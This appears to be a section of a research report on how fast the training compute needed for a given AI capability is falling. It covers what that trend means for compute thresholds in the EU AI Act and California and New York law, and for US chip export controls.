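| Scher, personal estimate | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
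| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 on single lines | 7 months |

### How much can go wrong

Each of Scher's lines passes through only two to eight models, so chance differences in release dates can produce absurd rates. Of the 12 lines, one falls 30,000-fold a year and another only twofold, though nine fall between fivefold and 70-fold. In an example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute would fall 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

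A commenter on Scher's post suspected that the average was high because of two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

Errors in the compute figures are harder to deal with, because few leading developers publish their figures. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 chips for 90 days and 100,000 chips for 165 days. That is a 4.6-fold range in chip-days, before accounting for how heavily the chips were used. Scher's method amplifies such errors because it picks the model with the least compute at each capability level, which can easily be a model whose compute was underestimated. An early version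 found that compute fell about 200-fold a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. With only the figures that Epoch AI is confident about, the median is 13-fold a year.

The 2024 formula has a different weakness because it treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much text to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the formula underestimates progress, because it attributes to the text gains that came from the methods. If companies with good methods use less text because they need less to stay ahead, it overestimates progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, a moderate positive correlation between the quality of methods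 and the amount of text gave an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a negative correlation of the same size gave 93 per cent.

Whitfill also found a sign that the real error makes progress look too fast. The formula converts the yearly fall in loss into an equivalent amount of text by dividing by β, the exponent for text. β was about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit but 0.37 in controlled experiments. If the experimental value is right, the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high, and the compute for a given loss halved about every six years instead of every eight months. In the 2026 review, Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill describes it as a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their data. Halving every six years would also be much slower than any of the controlled experiments suggest,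 so the full correction is probably too large.

Developers can also tune models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make later models look more capable than they are, which inflates the estimated rate. Ho thinks this calls for only a slight reduction, because much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

Reasoning models raise a further problem because they use more compute for each answer and so score higher from the same training. Scher replies that running a model is cheap compared with the harm it might do, citing a cost of about $24 for each successful software exploit. On this view, the saving in training compute still matters to a regulator worried about misuse, even if each answer costs more. The argument is weaker for long tasks that need a lot of compute.

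### Better data or better algorithms

All these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that data has accounted for most of that progress in recent years. Millidge accepts a few real algorithmic advances, above all reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but thinks better data has mattered far more than most of the others. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, have models write additional text, and pay for expert examples. Surge AI, a company that sells such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion as of August 2025, according to Ho's review.

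Ho finds Millidge's argument persuasive. Tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more compute-efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and Ho doesn't think the two designs differ enough to explain that. But Ho is not sure that data explains it either, since some estimates of progress stay high even when researchers try to leave out models that learned from other models. For pre-training, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports Millidge, since newer data saved more compute in its tests than newer model recipes did.

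In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tests a similar view against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold saving. To show that the numbers could fit, Byrnes guesses that roughly sixfold came from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from making fuller use of the chips and eightfold from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the experimental estimates.

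*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, lists more than a dozen innovations in recent Chinese models that the MIT experiments did not test. One of them, the optimiser Muon, by itself roughly halves the compute needed. A member of the MIT team answered that these innovations came after mid-2023, when their study ends. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised the estimate for core algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, from 3–5x to about 10x.

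The reply also compares Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, with two model families from 2023. Gopher matched their score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and no published algorithm explains the difference. Byrnes suggests that Gopher's data may explain it, since DeepMind trained it on about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, the comparison supports Whitfill's point about unequal developers, because the older model was ahead by more than two years of progress at the 2024 rate.

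Estimates differ on whether to count distilled models, which are trained with the help of a stronger model, sometimes on text it has written. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the original model. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify. Scher included distilled models because later developers will use existing models to train new ones.

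Scher's choice is better for measuring catch-up progress, but the resulting estimate applies only to developers who can use the outputs of a stronger model. Gains from better data are similarly limited when companies keep that data private. The fastest rates therefore apply to developers with good data and access to strong models. A group with only published algorithms would catch up more slowly.

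Distillation probably also explains why the cost of using models has fallen so fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell fivefold to tenfold a year, of which about threefold a year came from more efficient algorithms. The threefold figure measures the cost of running models, not training them, so it doesn't confirm the similar 2024 figure. Byrnes thinks developers achieved most of this gain by distilling large models into small ones.

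### A forecast for September 2026

Scher and the critic each made a forecast that could have tested the higher rates. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The critic forecast that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23, with an interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic's central figure implies a fall of about 13-fold, and Scher's a fall of about 20-fold.

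Nobody can now settle the forecasts as worded, because Artificial Analysis changed the index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the best models scored 50 on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. DeepSeek V3.2, a close relative of the model in the forecast, scored 42 on the new version, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April. Another revision in June lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro from 52 to 44. On 6 August the top score of any model was 63, so a model scoring 65 would have been the best in the world. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that the index had reached version 5.0 by November.

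A looser test is whether any small model had matched DeepSeek V3.2 by the deadline, and one had. In August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52. V3.2 would probably have scored below 42 on the August version, since the June revision lowered its successor's score.

However, the forecasts were about training compute, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active on each token, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cover only about 1.9 trillion tokens. Alibaba's older Qwen3-8B processed 36 trillion in training. If the new model processed as many, its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than that of the DeepSeek model it outperformed. Without knowing how many tokens it was trained on, we can't treat its score as evidence for either forecast.

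### GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training techniques. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

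The total compute behind GPT-5 probably didn't fall. Training compute covers only the final run, and OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The saving in training compute was also partly a one-off. Post-training used so little compute that developers could increase it without adding much to the total, but at the pace of 2025 it would soon have used as much as pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected the next flagship model to use more compute again.

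Even so, the case weakens the link between compute and capability among leading models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

DeepSeek gave a smaller example in July 2026. Its updated V4 Flash scored ten points higher on the Intelligence Index than the April version, which has the same architecture, and six points higher than the larger V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. If DeepSeek started from the same pre-trained model, an estimate that counted only pre-training would show a large gain with no additional compute.

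gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was trained with about the same compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's earlier models, which did not reason before answering, and estimated how much more compute the old approach would have needed to match the new score. Spread over the five years, the estimate implies that the compute needed for a given score fell between twofold and fivefold a year.

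This avoids one weakness of Scher's lines, because the two models are years apart and chance differences in release dates have little effect. But it uses only one pair of models and one test. The comparison also includes the effects of post-training and possibly distillation, since gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and may have been trained on the outputs of stronger OpenAI models.

### Why the experiments give lower rates

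The two kinds of evidence are fairly close for the period both cover. The MIT experiments imply that compute fell about 2.1-fold to 2.2-fold a year up to 2023, and the 2024 formula gives 2.8-fold. The disagreement with the estimates for 2023 to 2025 is larger and has several likely causes.

The MIT experiments and the speedrun compare models on the same text, so they leave out most of the gain from better data. They also cover only pre-training, while post-training greatly raises scores on the tests behind the later estimates. Epoch AI's tenfold figure for reasoning methods would raise the rate considerably if spread over two years. These methods may have sped up progress, in which case both sets of numbers could be right for their own periods.

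Estimates also differ because of their methods. Fitting a line through the models that used the least compute tends to select models whose compute was underestimated, and tuning to tests makes newer models look more capable than they are. Both can exaggerate how fast the required compute falls. The experiments probably understate it, since they left out many recent innovations. A reasonable guess is that better learning algorithms alone reduce the compute needed for a given capability about twofold a year. For everything a well-placed follower can use, including data, post-training and stronger models, a rate nearer tenfold is plausible, though the evidence would also fit half or several times that rate.

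### Compute efficiency is not sample efficiency

None of these methods shows how much text a learner needs to reach a given capability. Scher and the Epoch Capabilities Index compare capability with FLOP, and a developer can save FLOP while using more text. The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's saved FLOP by training smaller models on several times as much text.

Gpt-oss-20b shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It has 20.9 billion parameters, but only 3.6 billion are active on each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*. GPT-3 has 175 billion, all of them active. If both models were trained with the same number of FLOP, the rule of six implies that gpt-oss-20b processed almost 50 times as many tokens. The true multiple may be smaller, because reinforcement learning uses more compute per token. Some of the tokens may also have been repeats or text written by other models. But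 the comparison gives no evidence that the newer model learned more from each token.

The 2024 formula comes closest to measuring sample efficiency, because its factor h is the yearly gain in how well models use text. Ho and colleagues' fit attributed most of the algorithmic gain to h and little to g, the matching factor for parameters. But they could not tell whether models had become better at learning from text or developers had found better text to train them on. The split was also unstable. Ho reports that after small changes to the fitting procedure, the fit sometimes attributed most of the gain to g instead.

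With distillation, a small model may need little text if a stronger model wrote it, but the stronger model first learned from trillions of tokens. A person has no such teacher, so we can't conclude from fast catch-up progress that machines are closing the gap with human learning.

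## Legal thresholds: what they count and how they age

Lawmakers write compute thresholds as fixed numbers of FLOP, but the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, so a threshold covers less each year. How much less depends on which operations the law counts, and on whether the law is meant to cover the best models of the day or every model above some level of danger.

### The rules as they stand

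The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

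The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue, using evidence such as test scores, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and safeguards already built into the model do not count in its favor. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

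The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose AI if it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The developer must then document the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. It allows exceptions for models both above and below the threshold. For example, a model above it that can only transcribe speech does not count.

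In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and two states have since put the 10^26 threshold into law.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). Developers of such models must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

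New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. The final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

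California's definition depends on compute alone, so the state cannot regulate a capable model below the threshold without a new law. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition. It has to consider whether developers can apply a definition before training and whether outsiders can verify it, and both criteria favour compute over tests of capability.

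### Which operations count

Besides pre-training, developers use compute to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model) and to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. They also train large models mainly to teach smaller ones. The table shows which of these uses count under current rules.

| Use of compute | EU, 10^25 | EU, 10^23 | California, 10^26 |
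|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | No | No | Not mentioned |

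The European 10^25 threshold counts cumulative compute, including most work that improves the model before release, while the 10^23 threshold counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. According to an Epoch AI essay written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, the revoked American order counted pre-training and post-training compute together but left out synthetic data.

All these rules count tokens processed, including repeat passes over the same text. In one worked example, the Commission estimates that training a model with 2.6 billion parameters for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to pass the lower threshold. Counting the text only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

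### How a fixed threshold ages

The time until a capability drops below a threshold depends on how much compute it first took and how fast that compute falls:

years until it drops below = log(first compute ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly fall)

The table uses three rates from within the range that researchers have estimated from released models.

| Fall in compute each year | To a tenth (10^26 to 10^25) | To a hundredth (10^27 to 10^25) | To a thousandth (10^26 to 10^23) |
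|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months | 2.3 years |

These times are for well-placed developers, and a group with only published algorithms would take longer.

Some strong models are already below the European line. The estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, is less than half the threshold.

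The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Each year's best models therefore start further above a fixed threshold, and the compute needed to match their capabilities takes longer to fall below it. Each year of growth adds about 18 months if compute requirements fall 3-fold a year, eight months if they fall 10-fold, and six months if they fall 20-fold. A fixed threshold therefore covers new capabilities for longer than it covered old ones, but it also covers more models every year.

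A regulator could avoid that growth by raising the threshold along with the largest runs, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the biggest run so far. The number of models covered would then stay roughly stable, but the threshold would stop covering each capability, however dangerous, after the time in the table's first column. Two years after the first model that could help someone make a pathogen, many more groups could train one, and such a model would be no safer unless defences had improved.

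European law leans towards regulating whichever models are most advanced. Under the Commission's guidelines, the bar for "high-impact capabilities" should rise as models improve, so older capabilities are supposed to leave the systemic-risk class even if they remain harmful. California's findings also focus on the most advanced systems. Much of the apparent ageing of legal thresholds reflects a choice about whom to regulate, and lawmakers could choose differently.

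Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It gives two examples of relevant changes, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient chips make larger runs affordable, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

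### How many models the thresholds catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass each threshold. They projected that global AI compute would grow 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of the compute. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative totals, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

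| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The forecast for the European threshold looks about right so far, though the evidence is thin. Kumar and Manning cite a count of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, including six from the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is within the forecast range. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The forecast for all of 2026 is about 32.

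The American threshold is harder to judge. Two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, although the forecast predicted none by the end of 2024. But Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is usually estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of these models would therefore have fallen between the European and American thresholds. If developers keep finding ways to reach the frontier with less compute, the forecast will overestimate how many models pass 10^26 FLOP.

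Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every actual count. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database also leaves out many smaller models, so the true totals are probably higher. But some of the models will never reach the European market, so the Act won't cover them.

The number of models matters because regulators have few people to examine them. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, roughly one for every two models in the median forecast for the end of the year.

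This is one reason for pressure to raise the European threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to lighten the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the wider criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). As of April, the Commission had not committed to a change, and the July text of the Act kept the threshold at 10^25.

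Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. It would cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, about 14 to 16 new ones a year, with little change through 2028. A small office could handle that number, but as described above, models with capabilities that were recently at the frontier would soon fall outside the rules.

### Distillation and synthetic data

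Distillation creates the largest gap in the compute count. Much of a distilled model's ability comes from the training of its teacher, but the European guidelines exclude the compute used for that training. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a student with 5 × 10^24. The student's own count is below the threshold, but the student may still be covered because the guidelines treat everything a developer does after the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. They list distillation among the techniques that blur where a model begins and ends, but don't specify whether a smaller student always counts as the same model as its teacher. If a different company trains the student, for instance on answers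 bought from the first company, the student would normally be a new model with its own count.

The gap also affects the sample-efficient methods tested so far. Kim and colleagues distilled eight small models into one. If a developer did this at a larger scale, with 5 × 10^24 FLOP for each of the eight, training the teachers alone would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the European threshold. None of that compute would count toward the final model's total, and since no single teacher passed the threshold, the student would have no covered parent. A developer who instead merged the eight models' parameters would have to count all eight training runs, because the guidelines include merged models.

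New York's original bill would have closed part of this gap. It covered models distilled from frontier models if the student's compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for students would have been about 14 times lower than the main 10^26 threshold. New York probably dropped this clause when it adopted California's definition, which has no equivalent. The original bill's $100 million cost test would also have aged badly, because the same money buys more FLOP every year as chips improve.

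Synthetic data is a smaller gap in Europe because developers must count the compute used to generate private training text, including text they discard. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, according to Epoch AI. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A follower could therefore train on a large public collection written by a strong model without counting any of the compute used to generate it.

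Newer methods are harder to classify. The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to build practice environments for post-training, including the tools, tasks and marking guides. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite human text. Epoch AI notes that current rules do not neatly cover the compute used in these ways, even where they count compute used to generate synthetic data.

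### Post-training and compute at use

The current rules count a FLOP of post-training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, but some post-training adds far more capability per FLOP. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which Epoch thinks was built on GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so it would have added little to the total counted under the rules. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems, though some of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer.

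The European rule for companies that modify other people's models has the same weakness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the original pre-training compute. An outside company that made the same change would not have taken on those duties.

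This gap may shrink as post-training takes up more of the total compute. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, according to Epoch AI. Developers who do a lot of reasoning training may cross a threshold because of it.

None of the thresholds covers compute spent when people use a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how users can make an AI system more capable after training by letting the model work longer or make many attempts, building software around it that supplies tools and divides up the work, or giving it restricted material such as classified data. They cite a result in which Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini with a method that combines many attempts at a problem. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3-8B, the rule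 of six gives about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

Running a model with more compute helps only so much, because longer reasoning won't supply necessary knowledge that the model lacks. Goemans and colleagues also expect rules on models to remain useful. Timing is a harder problem for a threshold, because a regulator may test a model before release, find nothing alarming and then see somebody build a much more capable system from it without further training.

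### The argument over thresholds as a filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against fixed thresholds in the widely cited paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Small models increasingly beat much larger ones, and better data, post-training and extra computation when a model is used all raise capability while adding little to the compute that thresholds count. Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments had chosen would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments did use compute, she recommended thresholds that move with each year's models and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

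Heim and Koessler accept much of this description, but they argue that a first filter can be crude as long as tests decide what happens next. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defends thresholds on practical grounds. It argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive, would fall hardest on start-ups and would mostly examine models that pose no such danger. Other simple filters, such as the number of users, work only after release.

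The two sides mainly disagree about how often a dangerous model will fall below the threshold. If a filter picks out too many models, tests can correct the error, and the European procedure lets developers contest the result. If it misses a model, the error goes uncorrected because the model is never tested. The case for filters therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the largest training runs. This has been a reasonable assumption so far, and *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* relies on it when it suggests raising the threshold if tests of the biggest models find nothing dangerous. The paper deliberately leaves open whether a regulator should later lower the threshold as those abilities spread to smaller models.

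### What a sudden jump in sample efficiency would do

If developers saved text by using more compute, as the Slowrun contestants did, the filter would work at least as well as before. A method that saved both text and compute would threaten the law. If such a method cut both a hundredfold overnight, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24. That reduction would otherwise take two years if compute efficiency improved 10-fold a year, or about four years at 3-fold. At Heim and Koessler's price, the run would cost about $700,000. It would be far below the American threshold and at a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would have to produce little more than documentation and a copyright policy.

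If the largest developers learned of the method at about the same time as everyone else, they would probably use it with all their compute. Their models would still be the most capable and pass the thresholds, so regulators would see new dangerous abilities in those models first. The filter argument holds in this case, although older abilities would spread to small developers much faster than the law accounts for.

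The filter fails if a small laboratory finds the method and keeps it secret. Its model could be among the best in the world without regulators getting any signal before release. Hooker's objection to fixed numbers still holds in this case, but the moving threshold she recommends would also miss the model, which would use less compute than most others released that year. An index that includes other measures might catch it, depending on what they were. A well-funded laboratory such as Flapping Airplanes could easily afford enough compute to exceed every current threshold, but might not need to.

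European law could still cover a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. But someone would first have to notice the model, and the duties would begin only when the Commission informed the developer. A developer who expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, must notify the Commission in advance. California and New York have no equivalent power to designate models by capability.

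Lowering the threshold would catch such models, but also many others. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, four models were above 10^25 FLOP, 19 were above 10^24 and 54 were above 10^23. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold to match a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency would have covered more than 13 times as many models, and probably many more, since the database misses small ones. Most would have been ordinary models trained by the old methods. Once a few developers have a much better method, no single FLOP threshold separates their models from everyone else's.

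Legislators would also need to act quickly. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on a new threshold, but by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, it would have fallen about fivefold in that time. In California, the Department of Technology can only make yearly recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

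## Export controls when training needs fewer chips

A compute threshold applies to one model at a time, while chip controls limit the total compute that a rival country's companies can use for training, experiments and serving customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the restrictions' purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to "develop and deploy" frontier models.

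Export controls cannot stop a single training run of moderate size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total equal to about two million H100s. If all those chips could work together at 40 per cent of top speed, they would complete the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of December 2024, in about 70 minutes. But the same source finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

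When the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls below a legal threshold, the law stops covering new models with that ability. But export controls on chips can still work if the country imposing them gains as much from more efficient training methods as its rival does.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of who benefits when training gets cheaper. They adapted it from a 2020 paper by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe about learning from less data. A developer spends i dollars, which buy b FLOP, and those FLOP produce a model with performance p, measured for example by its loss:

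b = f_h(i)  and  p = f_a(b),  so  p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h depends on the price of chips, and f_a on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve over time, so the same money buys better performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call the two together "compute efficiency", so their term covers cheaper chips as well as savings in FLOP. Export controls affect f_h, because a restricted company gets fewer FLOP for its money or cannot buy the chips at all, but they don't change f_a.

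An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels no one has reached before. Pilz and colleagues compare three groups: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. They assume that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups get the same improvements, and that each can use only the models it trains. Under these assumptions, the large investors discover every new capability first, and the other groups reach it later.

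Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP a year and a follower with 10^25, and each year better algorithms triple what a FLOP achieves. The table shows each developer's effective compute, which is the FLOP needed to get the same result with first-year methods. The last column shows the actual FLOP needed for a capability that the leader could only just reach in the first year.

| Years passed | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | FLOP needed for the capability |
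|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The follower reaches the capability after about two years and one month. By then the leader has ten times the effective compute it started with, so the ratio between them has not changed. The delay does depend on the pace of progress, however, just as the ageing of a threshold does:

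delay in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same tenfold compute gap would delay the follower by only one year. If both developers also used five times as many FLOP each year, the delay would fall to about ten months with threefold efficiency gains and seven months with tenfold gains. Faster progress leaves the leader equally far ahead in compute, but gives its government less time to prepare before a rival has the same capability.

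### When one side gains more

The ratio changes if the improvements are unequal. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for any capability a hundredfold. If only the leader in the example has it, the gap in effective compute grows from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. If only the follower has it, the follower moves ahead by a factor of ten until the leader learns the method and finishes a new training run.

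Chip limits cannot rule out the second case, since many past innovations took very little compute to find. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with ten times less compute are unlikely to innovate much faster than the frontier companies. It acknowledges that scarcity pushes developers to take risks on methods that save compute, and credits DeepSeek with several inventions. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, the richest companies can pay for the best researchers, and most of the notable advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Secrets also leak. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute, and a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-prediction program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Frontier companies can also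 copy from developers with less compute, and copying is easiest when a developer publishes its model, as many Chinese companies do.

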